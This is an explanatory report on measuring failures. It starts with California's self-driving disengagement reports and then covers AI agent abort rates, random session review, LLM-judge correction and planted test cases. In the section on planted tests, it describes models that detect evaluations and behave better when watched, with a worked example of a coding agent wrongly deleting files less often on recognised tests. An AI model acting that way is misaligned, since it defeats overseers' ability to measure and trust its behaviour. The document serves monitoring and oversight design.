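All these companies had an interest in escaping a public ranking, most obviously Aurora, which ranked poorly. Waymo's and Cruise's criticism is harder to dismiss as an excuse, because they had little to gain from discrediting the figures. Claims Journal (2020) reports that in 2019 they averaged 13,219 and 12,221 miles per disengagement, and that both companies' cars needed less help from drivers than before.

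Defenders valued the reports mainly for making road tests visible to the public. In an AECCafe article, John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog says that only California's rules let people find out what happens when companies use public roads as "private laboratories". Arizona, Michigan and other states where companies were testing did not require such reports. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* would keep disengagements as one of several measures for deciding permits, along with collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews.

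These are reasonable uses, because they don't depend on one company's rate being comparable with another's. Consumer Watchdog went further in 2026, citing Nuro's figures as evidence that the company's planned robotaxi service with Uber was unsafe. At its 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025 instead of 244, so the increase is far too large to be chance. It could still come from new vehicles, harder routes or more complete reporting. The increase is a good reason for a regulator to question Nuro, but it doesn't by itself show that the cars became more dangerous.

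### Disengagements and crashes

People use disengagements partly because serious crashes are too rare during tests to show how safe the cars are. Consumer Watchdog quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety. At 9 million test miles a year, all the companies in California together would take 11 years to reach 100 million.

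A disengagement rate would be a good substitute safety measure if it predicted crashes. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used California's reports to classify the causes of disengagements, as the first part of a larger effort to define the crash problem of automated vehicles. This classification can show why takeovers happen, but not whether companies with more takeovers have more crashes. The Robot Report lists 105 disengagements and 22 minor crashes for Cruise over 127,516 miles in 2017, but one company's totals for one year can't establish a relationship between the two.

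Even a careful comparison of takeover counts could mislead, because a timely takeover prevents the crash it might have predicted. Suppose two companies' cars each have 100 failures that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Alert drivers at the first company catch 95, so it has 95 takeovers and 5 crashes. Distracted drivers at the second catch 80, so it has 80 takeovers and 20 crashes. The second company has fewer takeovers but four times as many crashes, although the two systems are equally good.

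Tests can also miss situations that matter later. Cruise had the second-best takeover rate in the 2020 figures. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes how, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the curb instead of stopping, and there was no driver aboard to take over. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. Years of takeovers by test drivers had not prepared the car for this situation, though one crash doesn't prove that the rate was worthless.

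### What California put in their place

The California DMV first tried to improve the reports. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (April 2025) proposed monthly reports with standard categories. Companies would have had to include takeovers that a simulation later showed to be unnecessary. The DMV said it used the reports to discuss problems with companies and to assess applications for driverless testing.

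By December, the California DMV had changed its mind. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) replaced disengagements with a narrower category after commenters complained about having to report routine takeovers. The final statement explains that disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and accepts the industry's argument that, of the available measures, they have the least direct link to safety, because drivers often take over for routine reasons. The companies being measured thus helped persuade the regulator to drop the measure, although their argument was sound.

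The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of the rules on 28 April 2026. The new reporting duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, so they could start no earlier than late August.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies that test with a driver to report monthly on each takeover in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, even if it only degrades performance. Companies must report the time, place and cause of each of these takeovers, regardless of what a simulation suggests would have happened without it.

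Driverless cars have nobody at the wheel to take over, so their operators must report immobilisations, in which a car stops and can't continue by itself. These reports include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Companies must also report crashes, mileage, police notices of traffic violations and hard braking. A braking event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

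San Francisco's transport agency called the new definition of a system failure "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one, though it did not necessarily oppose ending the disengagement reports (SFMTA, 2025). The concern is justified. Suppose a car with no faulty parts starts to turn in front of a cyclist, and the driver grabs the wheel. This was clearly a disengagement under the old definition, because safety required the takeover, but under the new one a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned and the software made a poor decision.

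Hard braking is a more objective measure because the car's sensors can record it without anyone judging whether a takeover was necessary. But SFMTA notes that a sudden stop may reflect either an excellent response to a surprise or a failure to drive carefully beforehand. The speed threshold also excludes almost every street except the freeways in San Francisco, where most of California's automated driving has taken place. The DMV kept this threshold to avoid collecting many harmless events.

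SFMTA also asked for mileage by county and large city, which would have allowed fairer comparisons. The adopted rules require only separate mileage totals for testing with and without a driver. In the example of companies A and B, readers still could not correct for differences in routes.

### From test drivers to software users

Abort rates are no better for ranking AI products than disengagement rates were for ranking self-driving cars. A car tends to have more disengagements if it drives mostly in the city or its driver is told to take over early, just as a coding agent tends to be stopped more often if it gets the hardest repairs or its users are impatient. California's disengagement reports, which the DMV has abandoned, also recorded who started each disengagement and why. An operator has less information than that if a log records only that someone pressed stop.

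But test drivers watch far more closely than most software users do. The new rules define a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who is expected to monitor the road and the system and can take over immediately. So in the abort formula, n (the chance that the person notices a failure) and s (the chance that they then stop the system) should both be high for test drivers. If a driver notices 95 of 100 dangerous failures and takes over each time, 5 are missing from the count, compared with 80 when n·s = 0.2, as in the chatbot examples.

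Takeover counts therefore tend to overstate failures, because trained drivers take over when they don't need to, while abort counts tend to understate them, because users let most failures pass. If attentive drivers rarely take over on varied roads, that is some evidence that the car seldom does anything obviously dangerous. A low abort rate is much weaker evidence of safety, because users may not have been watching or may have believed a wrong answer.

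Disengagements are also rare enough to examine individually. Waymo had 174 in a year, whereas the chatbot in the earlier examples has 6,000 aborts a day, so its operator can read only a sample.

An AI company could hire people to watch its agents as test drivers watch cars, but paid watchers can still miss failures. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands.

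## Measuring the failures that the counts miss

To find out how many failures its counts miss, an operator has to check sessions in which nobody pressed stop and no guardrail fired. There are far too many to read, but a random sample is enough for an estimate. In random review, experts or automated judges check sessions chosen at random, whether or not a signal fired. The method works best if the operator samples sessions with a signal separately from those without.

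### An example with a million sessions

Suppose a coding agent handles 1,000,000 sessions in a month, and 10,000 of them contain a signal that the operator considers suspicious, such as a blocked action or an abort that the user explained with "it did something wrong". Reviewers read 1,000 of these flagged sessions and find 120 real failures. At that 12% rate, the flagged group contains about 1,200 failures. They also read 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged sessions and find 6 failures, or 0.2%, which suggests about 1,980 in that group. The agent therefore failed in roughly 3,180 sessions, and about 38% of those were flagged.

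This estimate is based on only six failures, so it is imprecise. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% range is about 900 to 4,300 failures in the unflagged group. The signals' recall could therefore be as low as 22% or as high as 57%, and even at 57% they would miss about 43% of failures.

Each flagged session that reviewers read represents 10 sessions, and each unflagged one represents 330. An operator who pooled the reviews without weighting them would count 126 failures in 4,000 sessions and report a failure rate of 3.2%, ten times the correct estimate of 0.32%. Because unflagged sessions carry more weight, extra reviews would help more there. Reading 12,000 unflagged sessions instead of 3,000 would roughly halve the width of the range, while reading another 1,000 flagged sessions would hardly change the total.

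If the reviewers had found no failures in the 3,000 unflagged sessions, the failure rate among all unflagged sessions could still be as high as 0.1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A rate of 0.1% would mean 990 failures among the unflagged sessions, so the signals could be missing 45% of all failures even if the review found none.

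### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Because each unflagged failure stands for 330 sessions, a few wrong labels can distort the result. If reviewers mistake 1 good session in 1,000 for a failure, about three of the six failures they found are false. They will also overlook some real ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, adjusts for both kinds of mistake. Let p be the share of sessions that reviewers label as failures, r their recall and q their false positive rate. The true failure rate π is then

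π = (p − q) / (r − q)

This is the earlier formula for guardrail triggers, solved for π. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. If the reviewers' recall is 80% and their false positive rate is 0.1%, the 0.2% failure rate they found becomes 0.001 / 0.799, or about 0.125%. The unflagged group would then contain about 1,240 failures instead of 1,980.

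A second reviewer can remove most false positives by checking only the six sessions the first reviewer labelled as failures, but this doesn't recover the failures the first reviewer missed. To estimate how many failures reviewers miss, the operator can hide known failures among the sessions. If reviewers spot 40 out of 50 known failures, their recall is about 80%.

Operators often want a language model to judge sessions because it can read every one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to model judges and estimates r and q from a calibration set, a sample with known correct labels. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers routinely report raw judge scores without a correction or a confidence interval.

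The correction works poorly for rare failures. Suppose a model judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the true failure rate is 0.2%. The judge will label about 1.18% of sessions as failures, nearly six times the true rate. The formula recovers the true 0.2% only if the operator knows that the false positive rate is exactly 1%. If the operator believes it is 0.8%, the corrected failure rate is 0.42%, and if the operator believes it is 1.2%, the corrected failure rate is below zero. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 150,000 good sessions.

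Calibration sets can be far smaller than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews of scientific papers, used a model judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. In calibration, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, a false positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected figure to zero whenever the judge labelled less than 3.2% of a set as similar. With only 94 cases, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough for measuring a common failure, but it is far too wide for one that occurs in 0.2% of sessions.

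A model update can also invalidate the calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against using one calibration for several models, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. For example, a new model might write more confusing summaries of its work, raising the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 1.3%. With the old calibration, the new model would seem to fail about 0.34 percentage points more often, even if it was exactly as good. The error grows as r − q shrinks, so it would be more than four times as large for a judge with an r − q of 0.2. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses the related problem that judges are less reliable on some cases than others. It divides cases by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately in each group.

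A safer method is to have the model judge sort the sessions and people decide which ones are failures. In the example, the judge would pick out about 11,700 of the 990,000 unflagged sessions. If people read 1,000 of those, they would find about 153 real failures, which suggests about 1,780 among the 11,700. They would also read 2,000 of the sessions the judge passed and most likely find no failures, which allows for up to 1,470 among all the sessions it passed. The estimate would then run from about 1,500 to 3,500, which is narrower than 900 to 4,300 for the same 3,000 human reviews and doesn't depend on knowing the judge's error rates.

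### How Meta and YouTube estimate what their filters miss

Social media companies have used random review for years. They also publish how many posts or videos they remove, but a removal count has the same weakness as a trigger count. YouTube removed nearly 9.6 million videos between January and March 2021. That number would rise if people uploaded more forbidden videos, or if the filters caught a larger share of them. It doesn't measure how many forbidden videos people were still watching.

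Meta and YouTube estimate the share of views that show violating content, which Meta calls prevalence and YouTube calls the violative view rate. They count views because a post does harm only when people see it, and one post may have a million views while another has none (Facebook, 2019). Meta takes a random sample of views, and people label the content according to its rules. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views showed content that broke the rules.

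YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* says that sampling gives the company a fuller picture of the violations its systems may be missing. It put the rate at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than three years earlier.

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), which Google paid for, assesses how YouTube estimates its violative view rate. YouTube uses a classifier to sort views into four levels of risk, with a fifth group for videos that have no score. It samples the riskier groups more heavily and weights the results to match real traffic. In Barnett's simulation, the lowest-risk group had 80% of the views but only about half of the sample. YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily using the violation rates of the previous 90 days.

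Barnett found the method statistically sound but did not assess the classifier or the quality of the human reviews. The simulation also shows that random review is slow to detect changes. With 4,000 views a day and a true rate of 0.2%, a single day's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, so the rate could rise by 25% overnight without anyone noticing. Averaging over the 91 days of a quarter gives a margin of error of about 0.01 points, in line with the margins YouTube published. An AI operator would similarly need alarms to catch sudden failures and random review to measure the long-run rate.

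For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. A limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, for example, means that no more than 4 in every 10,000 views were of such content. By the rule of three, to support that limit a company would have to review 7,500 random views and find no violations.

Outside checks of these figures have mostly concerned the method. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an independent group called the measurements sound but recommended additional ones. The group compared prevalence with crime statistics, which also count victims and offenders. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an assessment that the company's figures for late 2021 were fairly stated under the specified criteria. That is useful assurance that Meta followed its own definitions, but it doesn't establish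 that those definitions capture the harm people experience.

The main criticism of prevalence is that it can be defined too narrowly. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's narrow definition left out much of the distress its products caused. Bejar had led Facebook's work on user safety and later consulted for Instagram. In surveys he cited, 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of those users reported the content, and only 2% of the reports led to its removal. Out of 10,000 users, that would be 5,100 with bad experiences, 51 reports and about one removal.

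Bejar repeated the criticism in August 2026 at a trial in which 29 US states accuse Meta of misleading the public about safety. According to MLex (2026), he testified that Meta's published prevalence for bullying, self-harm and suicide was around 0.05%, while the share of users who reported harm in internal studies was up to 100 times higher. Meta strongly disagrees with the allegations and says the states have no proof that anyone was misled.

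Both numbers could be right, because one is a share of views and the other a share of people. If 0.05% of views show harmful content, someone who looks at 100 posts a week has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one harmful post. The survey can also include harm from private messages, which Meta leaves out of its measurement, and from posts that Meta's rules allow. Similarly, if an AI system fails in 0.32% of sessions, a developer who runs 20 sessions a week would have about a 6% chance of a failure each week. An operator should publish both the failure rate per session and the share of users who experience a failure.

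An average can also hide harm to a small group. Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. It found that violent threats quadrupled after Meta relaxed its moderation in 2025. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased that year. Both claims could be true, because threats and hateful conduct are different categories, and comments aimed at 100 politicians are too small a part of Facebook to affect its average much.

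Rule changes and sampling mistakes can also affect the estimate. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that YouTube's rate will rise if its guidelines expand to cover new kinds of content. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) describes a bug that put some irrelevant data into the prevalence samples, although the bug made no significant difference.

Automating the measurement creates a newer risk. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes a fall in nudity's share of views on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If a company used similar models to remove content and to measure what remained, both could overlook the same posts, and the estimate would be too low. An AI operator has this problem if the model that judges its sessions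 resembles the one that runs its guardrail. Human reviewers should therefore label at least part of every sample.

### Planted test cases

Measuring a guardrail's recall by random review takes a lot of reading, because harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example of a guardrail that checked a million requests a day, only 100 were harmful and the guardrail missed 10 of them. To find one of those 10, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 requests that didn't trigger the guardrail.

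The operator can instead send its own harmful requests through the live system. Suppose it sends 200 a day and the guardrail blocks 180, a recall of 90%. Reviewers read a sample of the 1,090 triggers from real requests and estimate that about 90 of the 1,090 are correct. Dividing 90 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 real harmful requests, so about 10 got through.

If misuse then doubles and the guardrail's recall halves, the trigger count and its precision stay the same, as in the earlier table. But the guardrail now blocks only 90 of the 200 planted requests, a recall of 0.45. Dividing the 90 correct triggers in real traffic by 0.45 gives 200 harmful requests, 110 of which got through.

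The operator has to keep planted cases out of its ordinary statistics, since 180 extra triggers would raise the daily count by 17%. The guardrail and the people who investigate triggers should not be able to tell which cases are planted, so the operator should list them in a separate record. A planted command to delete a database should point to a disposable copy, in case the guardrail misses it.

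The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the planted cases resemble real ones. Suppose a guardrail catches 98% of direct requests for help with an attack but only 50% of those disguised as fiction. If 90% of the planted cases are direct, the measured recall is 93%. If half of the real harmful requests are disguised, the true recall is 74%, and the guardrail misses nearly four times as many as the operator thinks. Operators can reduce this error by reporting recall separately for each type of request and by adding new cases based on every failure found through random review or complaints, but they can't plant a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

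Planted cases can also test the AI model itself. In continuous evaluation, the operator runs a fixed set of tasks with known answers through the live system every hour or every day. This could have helped detect the misrouting bug that affected 0.8% of requests to one of Anthropic's models in August 2025. Suppose an operator runs 24,000 test tasks a day and the model normally passes 90% of them, but only 50% of those sent to the wrong servers. The overall pass rate would fall by just 0.3 percentage points. But if the operator also recorded which type of server handled each task, it would see about 96 failures among the 192 misrouted tasks, instead of the expected 19.

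These tests are less reliable if a model can detect that they are tests. Rao and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong files in 2% of real clean-up tasks, but in only 0.5% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the planted tasks, the measured rate is 1.1%, about half the true rate.

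As a precaution, the operator can build tests from real sessions, with the users' permission, instead of inventing them. The operator can also train a classifier to separate planted sessions from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the agent may be able to do the same, and the operator needs to change the details that gave the tests away. If the classifier fails, the agent may still recognise the tests from something the classifier missed. A simple filter that only scores text has no behaviour to adjust, so this problem affects tests of the model more than tests of such filters.

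### Cost, privacy and rare disasters

At 15 minutes each, the 4,000 reviews in the first example would take 1,000 hours, or about six people working full-time for a month. Coding sessions need reviewers who can program, and Rao and colleagues list hiring and training qualified experts among the barriers to monitoring. However, the work hardly grows with traffic, because a sample of 3,000 sessions measures a failure rate about as precisely for 100 million sessions as for one million. The expense is therefore modest for a large company, but a small one might have to settle for a quarterly estimate or a wider range.

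Privacy is a harder objection, because people whose sessions contain no signal have not complained and may not expect anyone to read their sessions. Rao and colleagues also point out that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that commitments to business customers may prevent sharing. Privacy rules can limit access even within a company, as they did when Anthropic investigated the faults in Claude.

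Tools such as Anthropic's Clio avoid some of this by giving staff aggregated information about how people use an AI system. Aggregation protects privacy but loses detail, a trade-off that Clio's developers discuss in a passage Rao and colleagues quote. A summary might show that many users ask an agent to clean up old code without revealing that it deleted the wrong branch for one of them. An operator could also have a model judge read sessions and store only a label for each, but people would still have to read some sessions to calibrate the judge.

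Those sessions can come from users who agree to let staff read them. Such users may not be typical, since a bank with confidential code is more likely to refuse than a student. The operator has abort and guardrail trigger counts for everyone, so it can use them to compare the two groups. If users who consent interrupt the agent in 9% of turns and the others in 6%, the sample probably contains too many experienced users, and the operator can give the experienced users' sessions less weight. This corrects only for differences that the operator can measure.

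The most serious objection to random review is that it will almost never find a catastrophe. If an agent destroys a customer's data once in 350,000 sessions, a random sample of 4,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including a case. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read more than a million sessions without finding a case to show that the true rate was lower than 1 in 350,000.

The operator can improve its chances by reviewing dangerous uses more often. Suppose the agent has permission to delete live customer data in 2,000 of the million sessions. If reviewers read all 2,000 and another 2,000 from the rest, they will find every catastrophe in the dangerous group. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea to measure very rare errors on benchmarks. The method identifies which kinds of case tend to cause failures and samples those more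 often. Each result is then multiplied by a weight, P/Q, where P is the probability of drawing the case in ordinary use and Q is its probability in the sample. Mixing in ordinary cases keeps any single weight from becoming extremely large.

Oversampling fails if catastrophes happen where nobody expected them. In the example, each of the 2,000 sessions sampled from the rest represents 499 others. If reviewers find three catastrophes in the dangerous group and none elsewhere, the estimate is three in a million. One catastrophe among those 2,000 sessions would raise it to about 500 in a million. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same problem with a method that makes a model's rare failures more frequent before sampling them. When the amplified sample contained few of the model's known failures, some estimates were far too low, and others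 were far too high because they depended on one rare failure that appeared by chance.

Near misses give an operator more cases to study. If a permission error or a guardrail stops 19 of every 20 attempts to delete live data, a million sessions with three losses would include about 60 attempts. The operator could also detect an increase in attempts much sooner, before the safeguards had failed more often. Still, no sampling method can show that an agent is safe enough to have unrestricted access to data that has no backup.

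### A monitoring design for a coding agent

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop individual outputs. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns over many tasks and change the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. A company that runs a coding agent needs all three, and decisions in each layer require different evidence.

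| Decision | Evidence needed | Role of aborts and guardrail triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Start an investigation | An alarm, a credible complaint or one severe attempted action | They raise most of the alarms |
| Estimate the failure rate | Random review of flagged and unflagged sessions | They sort sessions into groups |
| Roll back a release | More confirmed failures in the new version, or one severe failure traced to it | They suggest which sessions to read first |
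| Report to an authority | The facts of an individual event | They may help to find the event |

To decide when to investigate, the company charts aborts that users attribute to a mistake, separately for new and experienced users. It also charts blocked actions as a share of the actions checked. If either chart raises an alarm, a team reads sessions within a day. The same team receives complaints, and a single attempt to delete live data is enough to start an investigation.

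The investigators then check whether the extra signals are real failures. Suppose about 12% of flagged sessions are usually failures, and the number of flagged sessions doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 a month. If reviewers read 400 of the 20,000 and find about 48 failures, the rate is still 12%, and failures in the flagged group have doubled to about 2,400. If they find only about 24, the group still contains about 1,200 failures, and the increase comes from false alarms.

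Each month, the company estimates its failure rate from a random sample of sessions and publishes the estimate with its uncertainty range. A model judge sorts the unflagged sessions, and people confirm the failures. Reviewers read a larger share of the sessions in which the agent can delete data or change a live system. The company also plants known failures to measure what share the guardrail and the reviewers catch. Nobody uses these results to train the model or calculate bonuses.

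For a rollback, the company assigns users at random to the old or the new version and has reviewers judge the work without knowing which version produced it. Suppose the old version fails in 0.3% of turns and the new one in 1.3%. If reviewers read 1,000 turns from each, they should find about 3 failures in the old version and 13 in the new one, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. A comparison of abort rates would need about 400,000 turns to give equally strong evidence, or about four days at 100,000 turns a day split evenly between the versions. Review can require far fewer turns because reviewers ignore aborts that have nothing to do with failures.

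If the new version has destroyed someone's data and the investigators can trace the loss to the update, the company should roll back without waiting for this comparison. Rolling back usually takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so they don't need to understand the fault completely first.

For a legal report, the company has to establish what the agent did in the particular case, who suffered what harm, and whether the agent caused it. It should preserve the session log, the model version, the permissions and the guardrail's decisions as soon as a reviewer confirms a serious failure. An ordinary coding agent may not count as a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, but the Act's reporting duty could apply if the agent forms part of one, for example in critical infrastructure.

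The company should also record when it learned of the event, because the Act's deadlines run from then. This gives companies a reason to review fewer sessions, because the more they review, the more incidents they will find and have to report. Regulators could reduce that incentive by asking companies how many unflagged sessions they review as well as how many incidents they have found.
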